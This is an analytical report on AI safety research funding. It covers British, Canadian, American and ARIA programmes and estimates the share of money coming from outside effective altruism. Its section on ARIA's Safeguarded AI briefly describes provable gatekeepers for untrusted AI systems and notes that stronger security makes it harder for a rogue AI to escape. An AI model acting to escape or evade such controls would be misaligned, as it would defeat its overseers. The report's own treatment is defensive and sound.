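Canada and Australia paid into the British project instead of running separate competitions. The Canadian AI Safety Institute and CIFAR, a Canadian research charity, were among the original partners. *Calls open for global AI alignment research initiative* (Davidson, 2025) advertised the scheme to CIFAR's audience within a week of the launch. The Australian institute joined later. The British announcements don't give the sums, so it is unclear from them whether the contributions were substantial or mainly gestures of support.

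A smaller country that joins an existing fund can use British reviewers and research sponsors instead of finding its own, and its researchers don't have to apply twice. But the three governments then provide only one source of alignment grants between them. When the British institute cancelled the second round, Canadian and Australian researchers lost the chance to apply as well.

The US National Science Foundation (NSF) started earlier, with its Safe Learning-Enabled Systems programme. It funded academic research on how to design systems, including robots as well as software, that learn from data and still meet safety requirements with high confidence. Coefficient contributed a quarter of the programme's money. The remaining $15 million is less than half the value of the Alignment Project, which was about $36 million at OpenAI's exchange rate.

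The arrangement let the movement's largest donor reach university engineers who might never have applied to it, and let the NSF support more projects. But the programme was only partly independent of that donor. A newer American scheme, AI Forge, pairs the NSF with DARPA, the research agency of the US defence department. It could give academics funding that doesn't depend on AI companies or effective altruists, although it would depend on Congress and the priorities of the American military.

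## ARIA's Safeguarded AI programme

The British government also funds AI safety research through the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), which gives one person far more control over the money than the AI Security Institute does. ARIA budgeted £59 million for Safeguarded AI, a programme that set out to prove mathematically that AI systems will act safely. The programme started in mid-2024 and will end in late 2027. ARIA cancelled the programme's largest planned award in late 2025 and shifted the applied work towards cybersecurity in 2026. Only about £20 million of the budget is for AI safety research, narrowly defined.

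### One director instead of a committee

The Department for Business, Innovation, Science and Trade sponsors ARIA, which funds research through programmes and "opportunity seeds". According to ARIA's *Funding*, a programme has between £10 million and £100 million for a group of related projects, and an opportunity seed gives one team up to £500,000. ARIA also joined the Alignment Project and the joint call on multi-agent safety.

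ARIA relies on a programme director to select projects, whereas a research council relies on academic reviewers' scores. The director first writes a thesis, a public document that explains what the programme should make possible and what kinds of project could achieve it. The director then chooses projects that fit the thesis and complement each other. Experts inside and outside the agency review the applications, but only to advise the director. Directors must justify their recommendations to colleagues, and they withdraw from decisions in which they have a conflict of interest.

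This lets ARIA support ideas that most reviewers would consider unlikely to work, and it can change course in days. But a whole line of research can also lose its funding because one person changes their mind.

ARIA can also pay people who have no employer or company, as it told applicants in *Scaling Trust* (2026), for a later programme. Two Safeguarded AI grantees, David Corfield and Matteo Capucci, are independent researchers. They could take money from Schmidt Sciences' joint call only through a nonprofit. ARIA normally expects more than half of a project's spending to be in Britain.

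### A proof instead of a test

David Dalrymple, a software engineer who goes by "davidad", was the programme's first director. *Safeguarded AI* (Dalrymple, 2024) argued that the usual ways of checking AI models cannot show that they are safe. An evaluation puts a limited set of questions to a model, so even if all the answers are harmless, a user may find another question that produces a dangerous one. Red teams have the same problem, because even ingenious people cannot try everything.

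Dalrymple wanted to prove that the probability of an unsafe outcome is at most a small fixed limit for every plausible starting condition, even if there are infinitely many. The proof requires a mathematical model of the world, a specification of what counts as safe, and a certificate that a computer can check.

Suppose an AI system controls an electricity grid. The world model is a set of equations for how demand, weather, power stations and cables affect each other. The specification might limit the chance of a major blackout to one in a thousand. The certificate is evidence that the AI system meets this limit in the world model.

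One type of certificate, called a supermartingale, gives every state of the grid a danger score. The score is never negative, and it is at least 1 in any state that counts as a blackout. If the expected score never rises from one moment to the next while the AI is in control, the chance of ever reaching a blackout is no higher than the starting score. A grid that starts with a score of 0.001 therefore has at most a one-in-a-thousand chance of a blackout. Finding a suitable way to score a real grid may be very hard, but checking a proposed one is much easier. An untrusted AI system could search for the certificate, because a sound checker would reject a false one.

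Dalrymple called the complete safeguard a gatekeeper. Frontier models would help experts write the world model, search for proofs, and train a controller that was easier to verify. The gatekeeper would keep the controller within the agreed limits.

The weakness is that the proof applies only to the model of the grid. If the equations leave out a cyberattack on a substation, a valid certificate gives no protection against one. Dalrymple's answer was that human experts would audit the models, so the programme needed a mathematical language that both people and machines could use. This makes the assumptions easier to inspect, but auditors could still overlook something missing from the model.

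Dalrymple also hoped to change what governments and AI companies thought was possible. In his game-theoretic model, they would have good reason to agree to use superhuman AI only with such guarantees if the method took less than 15 years to develop and delivered more than 5% of unrestricted AI's economic value along the way. He assumed that people expected 30 years and 3%, and that a successful programme could shift their expectations to 13 years and 6%. These numbers were illustrative guesses, but in the model much of the expected safety benefit came from persuading others to adopt the approach, which good software cannot do alone.

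### How ARIA divided the £59 million

Each of the original programme's three parts responded to a common objection to Dalrymple's idea. Many researchers doubted that anyone could define safety in the real world precisely enough for a proof, so ARIA paid for the mathematics and software needed to write world models and specifications. ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* lists 22 projects funded by theory grants. Many use category theory, a branch of mathematics that studies how structures fit together, to combine models of different systems. Mirco Giacobbe at the University of Birmingham is working on supermartingale certificates, and Alessandro Abate's team at Oxford is developing ways to certify AI agents. At least seven of the 22 had closed by September 2026, according to ARIA's *Funded projects*.

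In February 2025, ARIA offered £14.2 million for the separate task of turning the theory into usable software. It expected to choose three to six teams (Innovate UK Business Connect's *ARIA*, 2025). Social scientists and lawyers could apply for a smaller strand on who should decide which risks are acceptable and how to govern the new tools.

Another objection was that an AI system with a safety proof would perform too poorly to compete. ARIA planned to give £18 million to one new organisation that would adapt frontier models to write world models and find proofs. Yoshua Bengio was to support the organisation as the programme's scientific director.

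Finally, sceptics thought businesses would ignore the safer systems even if they worked. Nine teams, two of them led by Oxford researchers, began looking for practical uses in April 2025, according to the University of Oxford's *Oxford researchers awarded ARIA funding to develop safety-first AI* (2025). The start-up HASH leads one of the applied projects, on the supply of medicines. It interviewed more than 80 people in the industry and built mathematical models of how drugs reach patients. ARIA intended to narrow the applications to between two and four areas in July 2026 and to have products or pilot schemes in use by the end of 2027.

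### The cancelled £18 million award

The machine learning organisation would have been the programme's most ambitious creation. ARIA's terms, set out in *Safeguarded AI* (2025), excluded companies and barred universities from hosting the work directly. Applicants had to propose a British nonprofit with strong cybersecurity and a board whose only duty was to ensure the technology served humanity, and they needed promises of at least £3.6 million from other funders. ARIA had already paid a handful of teams to spend three and a half months preparing proposals of up to 50 pages.

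ARIA stopped the competition shortly before the application deadline of 1 October 2025. Dalrymple explained the decision on 28 November in an interview, ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025). Every frontier model of the previous year had been more capable than he expected, and measurements by METR, a nonprofit that tests AI abilities, showed the same pattern. He now thought AI companies would soon produce many of the skills the new organisation was supposed to develop. A dedicated team therefore seemed much less valuable to him, and he told colleagues he would probably select nobody.

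ARIA's chief technology officer replied, "What if we just stop it right now?" Dalrymple quickly agreed, and the chief executive approved it on a call. A research council would have found it very hard to withdraw its largest award so quickly and so late, but at ARIA this was an ordinary use of the director's freedom. Applicants who had planned a new organisation and lined up donors still had good reason to be annoyed.

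The technical argument for cancelling was strong, because companies would soon sell cheaply a level of skill that would have taken two years and £18 million to reach. ARIA later cited a 2025 benchmark by Sergiu Bursuc and colleagues, which tested whether general-purpose models could write code from a formal specification and prove that the code met it. The models succeeded on 82% of tasks in the programming language Dafny, 44% in Verus and 27% in Lean.

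But better models could not replace the planned institution, whose independent board and high security were meant to keep careless people from obtaining powerful technology. Progress at AI companies made that problem more urgent. The award, worth two-thirds as much as all 60 Alignment Project grants together, would have started a new nonprofit laboratory, which science foundations rarely do. ARIA may have been right that the research plan was out of date, but it gave little explanation for abandoning the institution as well.

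### The revised thesis

ARIA moved the £18 million to the mathematical toolkit. In May 2026 Nora Ammann, by then director, set out a new thesis for the programme in *Safeguarded AI*. She argued that AI agents could write software much faster than people could check it, so the toolkit should let large numbers of agents produce code, designs and scientific models with proofs of their important properties.

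Because these agents work so fast, Ammann plans a system that would store programs and proofs in a database that many agents can search and change at once. Existing proof tools are designed for a person working on one file at a time. The database would check each proof before accepting the theorem, and would not have to recheck everything after later changes. People would concentrate on the specifications, because a correct proof is useless if the specification is wrong. The interface should therefore point out hidden assumptions and unusual cases for them to examine.

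The new thesis also drops the original route to global safety, an international agreement to use gatekeepers. Ammann considered a timely agreement less likely than before and chose to improve society's resilience instead. This is a much more modest goal, because verified software can make hospitals and power stations harder to attack but does not stop an AI company from training a dangerous model or releasing it without safeguards.

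ARIA gave a related reason for abandoning the second stage of the applications work. The aim had been to show that businesses could benefit from powerful AI behind a gatekeeper, as an alternative to giving everyone direct access through a chatbot. This aim made sense only if companies might keep their riskiest models off the open market. ARIA concluded that they would not, so the demonstration had lost much of its purpose. The existing teams could finish their projects, and a few might receive extensions.

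### The cybersecurity call

ARIA opened a £20 million call for cybersecurity projects on 20 May 2026. The call document, *Safeguarded AI* (2026), offered most teams £2.5 million to £3.5 million each to build important software and prove that it is secure. ARIA's chief executive, Kathleen Fisher, previously led an American military programme in which a helicopter with verified software withstood expert attackers. The difficulty with verification has always been the labour it takes. Researchers needed about 27 person-years to verify the 9,300 lines of seL4, the core of an operating system, and ARIA wants to find out how far AI can reduce the work.

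The teams work in eight-week cycles. They build and verify a component for six weeks, then a separate red team spends a week trying to break it. In the last week, the teams study the results and choose a new target. The attacks are necessary because a proof can be correct even if the specification overlooks a real danger. Teams may keep ownership of their software, but they must publish the specifications and proofs so others can check them.

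By November ARIA had backed eight projects with £22 million, slightly more than the advertised budget, according to the current programme page (ARIA's *Safeguarded AI*). The projects range from containing AI agents to protecting code on Android phones. The call remains open, with reviews every quarter. The most recent cut-off was 31 October (Innovate UK Business Connect's *ARIA*), and in early December the funding page (ARIA's *Safeguarded AI*) did not yet give a date for the next one.

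ARIA planned projects of 10 to 15 months, all ending by November 2027, so a team that starts after January 2027 will have less than the planned minimum of 10 months. ARIA expects to fund only a few more projects and may make no awards in some quarters. The toolkit's budget is fully allocated, which leaves cybersecurity as the programme's only open competition.

### How much of the money is for AI safety?

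On a broad definition, the whole £59 million counts as AI safety funding. The toolkit could help people use AI systems they do not fully trust, because they would only need to trust the proof checker. Better computer security also makes it harder for a rogue AI system to escape or cause damage, and for criminals to steal a powerful model. Over the programme's three and a half years, £59 million is about £17 million a year.

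A narrow definition includes only work whose main purpose is to make AI systems themselves safe. It excludes the £22 million for cybersecurity, since most of that software would need protection from human attackers anyway, and the £18 million that ARIA moved into general verification tools. The remaining £19 million is for work that ARIA planned under the original safety thesis. The project on containing AI agents also fits this definition. If its grant were the average size of the cybersecurity grants, the total would be just under £22 million, or about £6 million a year.

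This estimate could be too low or too high. If the £14.2 million for the software platform comes out of the £19 million, less than £5 million is left for the 22 theory projects, the nine applications teams and everything else. That seems too little, so part of the £18 million may have gone to work that the narrow definition should include. But a strict critic could also exclude the platform, because it will now serve many purposes besides AI safety. All these figures are budgets or awards, and ARIA may not yet have paid them out in full.

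ARIA's description of the programme supports a narrow count of AI safety funding. In 2024 the programme's goal was "to usher in a new era for AI safety" (ARIA). It now aims to make society more resilient by verifying critical systems. The narrow count is also more useful for judging how much the field depends on its older donors, because an alignment group that lost its grant from Coefficient could not replace the money by offering to verify a phone's operating system.

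### From Dalrymple to Ammann

Dalrymple became technical advisor in 2026, and Ammann replaced him as director. Ammann had been Safeguarded AI's technical specialist since before the programme began, and ARIA says she was in effect already running it with Dalrymple. She also took part in the conversation that led to the cancelled award. ARIA kept the existing toolkit contracts and funding unchanged.

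ARIA's directors choose the projects, so their backgrounds matter more than those of most public officials. ARIA's biography of Dalrymple mentions that he worked at Twitter, helped invent the cryptocurrency Filecoin, and spent five years developing his ideas about mathematical guarantees for AI. It does not mention who paid for those five years. ARIA's announcement of the handover describes Ammann's experience on the programme but not her earlier career. Neither account names an effective-altruist employer or donor, but both are too brief to be evidence that the directors had no such ties.

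The programme has some common ground with effective altruism. Dalrymple's thesis cited the public statement that compares the risk of extinction from AI to pandemics and nuclear war. One of the theory grants went to Vanessa Kosoy of the Association of Long Term Existence and Resilience for Learning-Theoretic AI Safety. But most of the other theory grants went to university researchers in logic, probability and computer science. Taxpayers provide the money, and ARIA requires a benefit to Britain, so the programme falls outside effective altruism regardless of its directors' personal views.

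### Scaling Trust

Scaling Trust, ARIA's newer programme on AI agents, has a budget of £49.8 million but adds little to the total funding for safety. Alex Obadia directs the programme, which is developing ways for agents to negotiate and do business securely when they have no reason to trust each other. It centres on the Arena, a physical space in Britain where agents will run small businesses, make payments and operate machines, and where teams will compete for prizes worth several million pounds (ARIA's *Scaling Trust*).

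The programme's subject overlaps with the joint call on multi-agent safety, but its whole budget can't be counted as safety funding. In its answers to applicants in early 2026, ARIA wrote that "this is not an AI safety programme" and that proposals with too much focus on safety would be at a disadvantage. It suggested that applicants with such proposals look at Safeguarded AI instead. By then ARIA had cancelled Safeguarded AI's machine learning award, and the programme's next call was for cybersecurity.

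Most of the first Scaling Trust grants are for practical tools. Martin Kleppmann at Cambridge and Martin Pompéry of the SINE Foundation lead a centre for cryptographic infrastructure, and another Cambridge team is putting identifying marks into robots' movements (ARIA's *Funded projects*). Two theory teams are closer to AI safety. Their subjects include "self-proving" models, which learn to give a checkable proof with each answer, and whether confidentiality can be part of an AI system's design. ARIA offered at most £3 million for a theory grant, so counting both as AI safety funding would add no more than £6 million. ARIA reviews new proposals for tools and theory every quarter and plans another call in mid-2027.

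## How large the new money is beside effective-altruist money

In 2025, funders outside effective altruism supplied about 2% of the grants for AI safety if only the main foundations are counted, or about 13% if the largest government and industry programmes are included. In 2026 the share could reach 15% or stay near 2%, depending on whether the OpenAI Foundation gives the $250 million that Manifund expects. The new funders have grown, but effective-altruist funders have added far more dollars, mainly because Coefficient Giving is on track to commit over $1 billion to AI work in 2026.

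The new funders' share is N / (N + E), where N is the money from funders outside effective altruism and E is the money from effective-altruist funders. Both count only grants to people outside the funding organization. They exclude spending on AI companies' safety teams and on the UK AI Security Institute's own researchers, because a university group or nonprofit cannot apply for that money.

### The main funders

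Manifund's bulletin has the most convenient figures, which are estimates of what each funder gave in 2025 and will give in 2026. The table uses the 1 November 2026 version. Its rows include Lightcone Commons, a new grant process funded by Jaan Tallinn, Dustin Moskovitz and others, and BlueDot Impact, a training organisation that began making grants at scale in 2026 and has Coefficient among its backers. The table puts AISTOF and the Astralis Foundation under E for now, although too little is public about their donors to classify either.

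| Funder | Group | 2025 ($ million) | Expected in 2026 ($ million) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | E | 409 | 1,000 |
| Longview Philanthropy | E | 60 | 200 |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) | E | 35 | 64 |
| Macroscopic | E | 30 | 100 |
| AISTOF | E (undetermined) | 15 | 40 |
| Manifund | E | 6 | 8 |
| Long-Term Future Fund, then Transformative AI Fund | E | 1.2 | 4 |
| Astralis Foundation | E (undetermined) | no figure | 100 |
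| Lightcone Commons | E | 0 | 45 |
| BlueDot Impact | E | 0 | 11 |
| Schmidt Sciences | N | 10 | 20 |
| OpenAI Foundation | N | 0 | 250 |
| GTR AI Safety Fund | N | no figure | 10 |
| **Total** | | **566.2** | **1,852** |

In 2025, new money from outside effective altruism came to $10 million, all of it from Schmidt Sciences, while effective-altruist money came to $556.2 million. The new money was 1.8% of the $566.2 million total. Counting AISTOF's $15 million as new money instead would raise that share to 4.4%.

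This count is too low because the bulletin has no row for any government. It mentions the Alignment Project only in its notes on two of the project's backers, AISTOF and Halcyon Futures, and lists the Frontier Model Forum's AI Safety Fund among the funders left out of its table. The bulletin also slightly overstates Coefficient's AI giving. Manifund's $409 million total combines two of Coefficient's funds, one for AI ($324.3 million) and one for opportunities across all global catastrophic risks ($85 million), and some of the second fund's grants may have little to do with AI.

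### A more generous count for 2025

The next calculation makes the comparison fairer by including public and industry programmes in the new money and counting only the AI part of the older donors' giving. It converts pounds at $1.34, the rate implied by OpenAI's gift to the Alignment Project, and divides ARIA's £59 million evenly over the three and a half years of Safeguarded AI.

| Item | Working | $ million |
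|---|---|---|
| Schmidt Sciences | first cohort | 10.0 |
| Alignment Project | £27 million × 1.34 | 36.2 |
| AI Safety Fund | second cohort | 5.0 |
| ARIA, Safeguarded AI | £59 million ÷ 3.5 × 1.34 | 22.6 |
| **N** | | **73.8** |
| Coefficient Giving | AI commitments only | 351.0 |
| SFF | AI grants only | 29.0 |
| Longview, Macroscopic, AISTOF, Manifund, Long-Term Future Fund | 60 + 30 + 15 + 6 + 1.2 | 112.2 |
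| **E** | | **492.2** |
| **N / (N + E)** | 73.8 ÷ 566.0 | **13.0%** |

The result is slightly more than one eighth. Nearly half of N comes from the Alignment Project, whose awards the institute announced only in February 2026 and whose grants can last two years. Counting all of it in 2025 is generous and means none of it can be counted in 2026. The ARIA figure is also generous, and using the narrow estimate of its AI safety spending, about £6 million a year, lowers the share to 10.7%.

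N is highest if it also includes the $7.1 million that the Future of Life Institute gave in 2025 and the roughly £9 million ($12 million) in the AI Security Institute's two smaller schemes, and if AISTOF counts as independent. N would then be $108 million and the share 18.5%, so effective-altruist funders would still have supplied more than 80% of the money.

### Coefficient Giving's growth

Coefficient Giving has grown so fast that a new programme can look substantial beside it at launch and small a year later. It committed $168 million to technical AI safety, security and field-building in 2024 and $351 million in 2025, according to its *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026). In August 2026 alone it committed $352 million, slightly more than in all of 2025.

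Coefficient Giving's leaders did not clearly expect its AI giving to grow this much in 2026. In March, its *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2026) said that AI giving might not "increase dramatically" that year, because staff time might be better spent creating organisations that could absorb more money later. By May, Coefficient Giving (2026) planned to allocate around $1 billion to AI safety and catastrophic biological risks together. In September, it expected to pass $1 billion on AI alone, and it had already given more than $150 million for biosecurity.

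The technical part of this work has grown even faster than the rest. Coefficient's grants for technical AI safety rose from $46 million in 2024 to $157 million in 2025, across more than 200 awards. The 2024 figure matches the usual estimate of all Coefficient's AI safety grants in 2023, but the two come from different counts. Better models had made experiments easier to run, and Coefficient concluded that the field now lacked money and people more than promising research ideas. It issued a detailed request for proposals and simplified its grant approval process.

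Single grants from Coefficient are now larger than whole programmes elsewhere. Its biggest AI safety grant, $160 million for a new alignment organisation called Resolution, is more than four times the total for all 60 Alignment Project awards. Redwood Research, which studies how to control untrustworthy AI systems, is due to receive more than $70 million over two years. Epoch AI is getting $68 million over three years; its $6.9 million grant in 2023 was among Coefficient's largest that year. Coefficient also approved $10 million for an institute led by the mathematician Jacob Tsimerman, 12 days after the first conversation. That grant equals the total for Schmidt Sciences' first cohort.

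Staff time limits Coefficient more than money does. *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers*, a call for applicants to Coefficient's AI teams, estimated that one new grantmaker would probably move more than $30 million in the first year and might move over $100 million. On that estimate, one recruit could add three times as much to E as Schmidt Sciences' safety programme added to N in 2025. Manifund counts 43 people on Coefficient's AI grantmaking teams and estimates that about 75 of Coefficient's 217 staff work on AI, including support staff.

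AI is only part of what Coefficient funds. TNW's *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs* (2026) reports that Coefficient has given about $7 billion since 2014 and expects to give $2 billion in 2026, about half of it to global health charities that GiveWell recommends. That leaves about $1 billion for everything else, which is hard to reconcile with over $1 billion for AI plus funding for biosecurity, farm animals and economic growth. The $2 billion may be an estimate of payments in 2026, while the AI total may include promises for later years.

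### The OpenAI Foundation and the 2026 share

Based on Manifund's figures for 2026, the new money is $280 million: $250 million from the OpenAI Foundation, $20 million from Schmidt Sciences and $10 million from GTR. Effective-altruist money is $1,572 million, so the new money is 15.1% of the combined total (280 / 1,852). Without the OpenAI Foundation, the share is 1.9% (30 / 1,602), almost the same as the simple count for 2025.

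One unconfirmed estimate therefore accounts for nearly all of the apparent progress. The only published figure is more than $130 million for the foundation's whole resilience programme, and model safety is one of the programme's four parts. If the entire $130 million went to AI safety and no more money followed, the share would be 9.2%. If model safety received a quarter of it, the share would be 3.8%. The 3.8% case is closer to the research that Coefficient and Schmidt Sciences fund, but the 9.2% case is a fairer comparison with Coefficient's total, which also includes security and field-building.

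AISTOF and Astralis, the two funders whose independence from effective altruism is undetermined, matter more in 2026 than in 2025. Together they account for $140 million in Manifund's table, nearly five times as much as Schmidt Sciences and GTR. If both are independent, the independent share would be 22.7% with the OpenAI Foundation and 10.6% without it. We would therefore learn more about the field's independence from a list of Astralis's donors than from the results of all three Schmidt calls.

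Including the other new programmes raises the new money's share less than one might expect from their number. A year of Safeguarded AI is worth about $23 million, Mercor has promised $5 million, and a fifth of Nvidia's computing pledge is $50 million at its stated value. With these included, N is $108 million without the OpenAI Foundation and $358 million with it, which gives shares of 6.4% and 18.5%. Nearly half of the smaller sum is Nvidia's computing time. AI Forge, the American programme, would add a little more through awards of about $1.5 million each, but Manifund does not give the number of awards.

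### How reliable these figures are

The bulletin counts some dollars more than once. Coefficient gave BlueDot $25.6 million over three years in 2025, and BlueDot's own grants appear as a separate row in 2026. AISTOF had passed $2.8 million through Manifund by November, and the Long-Term Future Fund put about $2 million of its remaining money into Lightcone Commons. Almost all of this duplication is among effective-altruist funders, so it makes N look slightly smaller than it is. Even deleting BlueDot, Manifund, Lightcone Commons and the Transformative AI Fund entirely would raise the 2026 share only from 15.1% to 15.7%.

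Multi-year grants make a bigger difference to annual totals. If Coefficient's commitments lasted two years on average, spreading them evenly would give 2026 half of that year's $1 billion and half of the $351 million from 2025, or about $675 million. The non-EA share, excluding the OpenAI Foundation, would then rise from 1.9% to 2.3%. This is a better guide to researchers' budgets because they can spend only what arrives in a given year. However, few funders publish enough payment dates to make the same adjustment for everyone.

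Unpublished grants mostly lead people to underestimate E. On 1 November, the two Coefficient funds in Manifund's count listed $287 million in grants for 2026, less than a third of what Coefficient expected to commit to AI by the end of the year. The database omitted the grant to Resolution, the new Redwood grant and the one for Tsimerman's institute. Entries also change after publication. In two weeks, the 2025 total for the catastrophic-risk fund fell from $97 million to $85 million, a drop larger than Schmidt Sciences' safety spending for the year. Schmidt also has unpublished sums, but its second cohort would add only $10.5 million even if every grant were the maximum size.

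Pools with several kinds of donor are harder to allow for. Coefficient directed just over $1 billion to all causes in 2025, including more than $200 million from donors other than Good Ventures. If its AI grants had the same mix, about $70 million of the $351 million came from these other donors, nearly as much as the whole of N in the generous count. Counting that $70 million as money from outside effective altruism would double the outside share to about a quarter. There are good reasons not to, since Coefficient's staff chose the grants by its own criteria and some of the donors may be effective altruists themselves. But classifying the money only by its source would require knowing more about these donors.

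Adding up what recipients report does not solve this problem. *FAR.AI Secures Over $30 Million in Multi-Funder Support* names Coefficient, SFF, Schmidt Sciences, the AI Safety Fund and the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a research centre in Washington, among the laboratory's main supporters in 2025, but gives only a combined figure. Assigning all $30 million to effective-altruist funders or to the others would be wrong, and adding it to the funders' own totals would count the money twice.

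Promised money does not always become grants. Jed McCaleb's Navigation Fund announced that it would give $20 million a year to AI safety, twice what Schmidt Sciences awarded in 2025. Manifund concludes that the money seems not to have materialised, and the promise is no longer on the fund's website. Grants that do go ahead take time to reach recipients. According to Inside Philanthropy, by late September the OpenAI Foundation had announced $815 million across all its programmes, approved over $750 million in grant agreements and disbursed nearly $200 million. If its AI safety grants move at the same pace, perhaps $60 million to $70 million of the estimated $250 million would have reached recipients by that stage.

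The 2026 estimates can also change a lot even when funders do nothing differently. An earlier version of Manifund's table gave an estimate of $350 million for Longview, based on half a year's growth in a running total on Longview's website. The current estimate is $200 million, based on hiring material that Longview has since removed. The $150 million difference is five times the combined total for Schmidt Sciences and GTR. Every percentage here therefore needs a wide margin of error, though none of these corrections by itself would bring the new funders close to half.

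### Three other ways of counting

Nirit Weiss-Blatt, a technology and media writer who criticizes the recipients of effective-altruist money, has been adding up that money for longer than Manifund has. Techdirt's *2023: The Year Of AI Panic* gave her total as half a billion dollars since 2014, compiled from the funders' websites and public donation databases. By November 2025 her total was over $1 billion. Fortune (2025) reported that David Sacks, who advised President Trump on AI, had used her research to argue that public distrust of AI was manufactured. In October 2026 she published a map of $2.9 billion in funding, about 71% of it from Coefficient.

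Her figure of about $2.1 billion for Coefficient is plausible. *An Overview of the AI Safety Funding Situation*, a survey last updated in January 2025, puts Coefficient's AI safety grants before 2024 at $336 million. Adding $168 million for 2024, $351 million for 2025 and $1 billion for 2026 gives about $1.9 billion. Her higher figure probably reflects a wider definition, since she is interested in advocacy and policy groups as well as laboratories.

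But the other 29% of her map is not the share of independent money, because she set out to trace the organisations that warn of extreme risks from AI and the donors behind them. Tallinn and Sam Bankman-Fried therefore appear alongside Moskovitz. She also counts Vitalik Buterin as part of the effective-altruist circle, although the institute that received his largest gift denies any affiliation with the movement. A verification project at ARIA or an economist's grant from the Alignment Project would matter little for her purpose. Her work is good evidence that Coefficient dominates one part of the field, but weak evidence of how much money exists elsewhere.

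Manifund also runs Trace, a database intended to cover all AI safety funders. By November 2026 it listed over 4,900 grants and $3.5 billion in AI safety funding from more than 800 funders. Manifund collects the records, mostly automatically, from funders' websites, American tax filings and recipients' announcements. AI assigns most of the subject labels, which may be wrong. Where a fund reports no total, Manifund enters its best guess, and it openly defends using made-up statistics when the alternative is having none.

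That practice suits a database meant to give a rough picture, but it limits what readers can conclude from Trace. Trace lists $47 million for AISTOF over the fund's lifetime, but only 9% of that can be assigned to particular grants. Its estimate for AISTOF in 2026 is $25 million, while the bulletin's, based on private communications, is $40 million. The same organisation produces both, so even if the figures agreed, neither would independently confirm the other. Trace is most useful for looking up individual grants and checking whether two funders have reported the same money.

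*A Genealogy of AI Safety* (2026) concludes instead that government money overtook philanthropy around 2023. It attributes $159 million to the UK AI Security Institute and $74 million to ARIA, with smaller sums for Canada, the United States and Australia. The institute's three grant schemes total about £36 million ($48 million), so more than $110 million of the $159 million must be for something else, most likely the institute's own work. The study also counts only itemised grants, not donors' annual totals, so it leaves out much of what Coefficient gives. Its total for all funders from 2024 to mid-2026 is about $335 million, less than Coefficient says it committed to AI in 2025 alone.

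Government research matters to the field, whether or not outsiders can apply for the money. Adding the institute's £66 million budget for 2025/26 to the generous count would bring N to about $162 million and the share to a quarter. But the institute can't replace a nonprofit's grant by hiring more civil servants, and a count that included its budget would also have to include the AI companies' own safety teams to be consistent.

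### Faster growth from a larger base

At least one published estimate has put the non-EA share higher. *An Overview of the AI Safety Funding Situation* listed $111.2 million in total for 2024, including $10 million from the US National Science Foundation, $9.9 million from OpenAI's Superalignment grants, $5 million from the Future of Life Institute and $3 million from the AI Safety Fund. Those four add up to $27.9 million, or 25% of the total.

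However, the survey counted only $63.6 million from Coefficient, which now reports $168 million for that year, and $13.2 million from SFF, which now reports $41 million for all causes. It did not list Longview, which directed at most about $30 million in 2024, less than half its 2025 total. With these changes, E is roughly $245 million. Subtracting the quarter of the National Science Foundation's money that came from Coefficient reduces N to $25.4 million, and the share falls to about 9%.

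| | 2024 | 2025, generous count | 2026, without the OpenAI Foundation | 2026, with it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| N ($ million) | 25 | 74 | 108 | 358 |
| E ($ million) | 245 | 492 | 1,572 | 1,572 |
| N / (N + E) | 9% | 13% | 6% | 19% |
| E minus N ($ million) | 220 | 418 | 1,464 | 1,214 |

From 2024 to 2025, money from the new funders grew faster in percentage terms than effective-altruist money, because the Alignment Project made all its awards in one round. From 2024 to 2026, excluding the OpenAI Foundation, the new money grew about fourfold and effective-altruist money more than sixfold. Without Nvidia's computing pledge as well, the new money would have little more than doubled. If the OpenAI Foundation does give $250 million, the new money will have grown faster in percentage terms over the two years, but the dollar gap will still have widened from $220 million to about $1.2 billion.

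The coverage of these counts varies from year to year. Astralis, for example, appears only in 2026, although it had given away more than $30 million in its first 18 months. Without Astralis and AISTOF, E would still triple between 2025 and 2026.

A much larger source of money could change the ratio within a few years. The writer Nan Ransohoff estimates the charitable wealth of the OpenAI Foundation, Anthropic's founders and Anthropic's employees at about $370 billion, TNW reports. If they gave away 10% of it a year, or $37 billion, and 1% of that went to AI safety, the field would gain $370 million a year. That is slightly more than the table's 2026 figure for N with the OpenAI Foundation included, $358 million. The projection depends on both companies going public as planned, at close to their current valuations. Some of the new donors may give through Coefficient, which is preparing for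 more philanthropic money from the AI boom, and those gifts would count towards E.

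## People and money shared between the new funders and effective altruism

A grant from a new funder can still depend on effective altruism. The new funder may have taken advice on the grant from someone at an effective-altruist funder, or hired someone from one to make it. The recipient may also rely on an effective-altruist donor for rent and salaries while the new grant pays for one project. There are documented cases of each. Shared advisers and former staff mostly reflect how few people know the field well. Shared recipients are a more serious weakness, because a nonprofit that closed after losing its main donor could not finish the new funder's project either.

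### Advisers in common

The advisory board of Schmidt Sciences' safety programme has five members, according to Manifund: Percy Liang, Yonadav Shavit, Ajeya Cotra, JueYan Zhang and Mark Greaves. Greaves is a vice president of the foundation. A copy of the programme's page on Granted AI lists four members by job title: an associate professor of computer science, a member of OpenAI's technical staff, a senior program officer at Open Philanthropy, and the manager of the AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund (AISTOF). Only one of the four outside advisers therefore worked for a funder that clearly belongs to effective altruism, and one worked for an AI company.

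That adviser was Cotra, who led Coefficient's technical AI safety programme in 2024 and helped plan its AI giving in 2025, according to METR's *Ajeya Cotra*. Her title on the copied page suggests that she joined Schmidt's board while she still worked at Coefficient, the field's largest donor. She now works at METR on the risk of losing control of advanced AI.

Zhang manages AISTOF, advises Schmidt Sciences, makes speculation grants for the Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF), and chairs the investment committee of Founders Pledge, a charity that advises entrepreneurs on giving (The Org's *Jueyan Zhang* lists all four positions). SFF has about 40 speculation grantors, and each can award roughly $400,000 to $500,000 without waiting for the main round. AISTOF also contributed to the Alignment Project. Zhang's work for SFF is a modest reason to group AISTOF with the effective-altruist funders,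 because it bears on who chooses the grants, but it doesn't show whose money AISTOF spends.

The published list of Schmidt's advisers does not describe their duties. They may rank proposals, help write the research agenda, or just comment when the staff ask. Their advice could explain why the 2026 agenda resembles what Coefficient funds, though many academics who work on alignment would have suggested the same topics. The advisers also did not keep the programme from funding the sceptic Arvind Narayanan.

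If the same few people advise several funders, an idea they consider hopeless may get no funding from any of them, even though their money comes from different sources. The Alignment Project had a similar link through Buck Shlegeris, who helped guide its research priorities and whose organisation, Redwood Research, is one of Coefficient's largest grantees. But he was one of several outside advisers, and a selection board made the awards.

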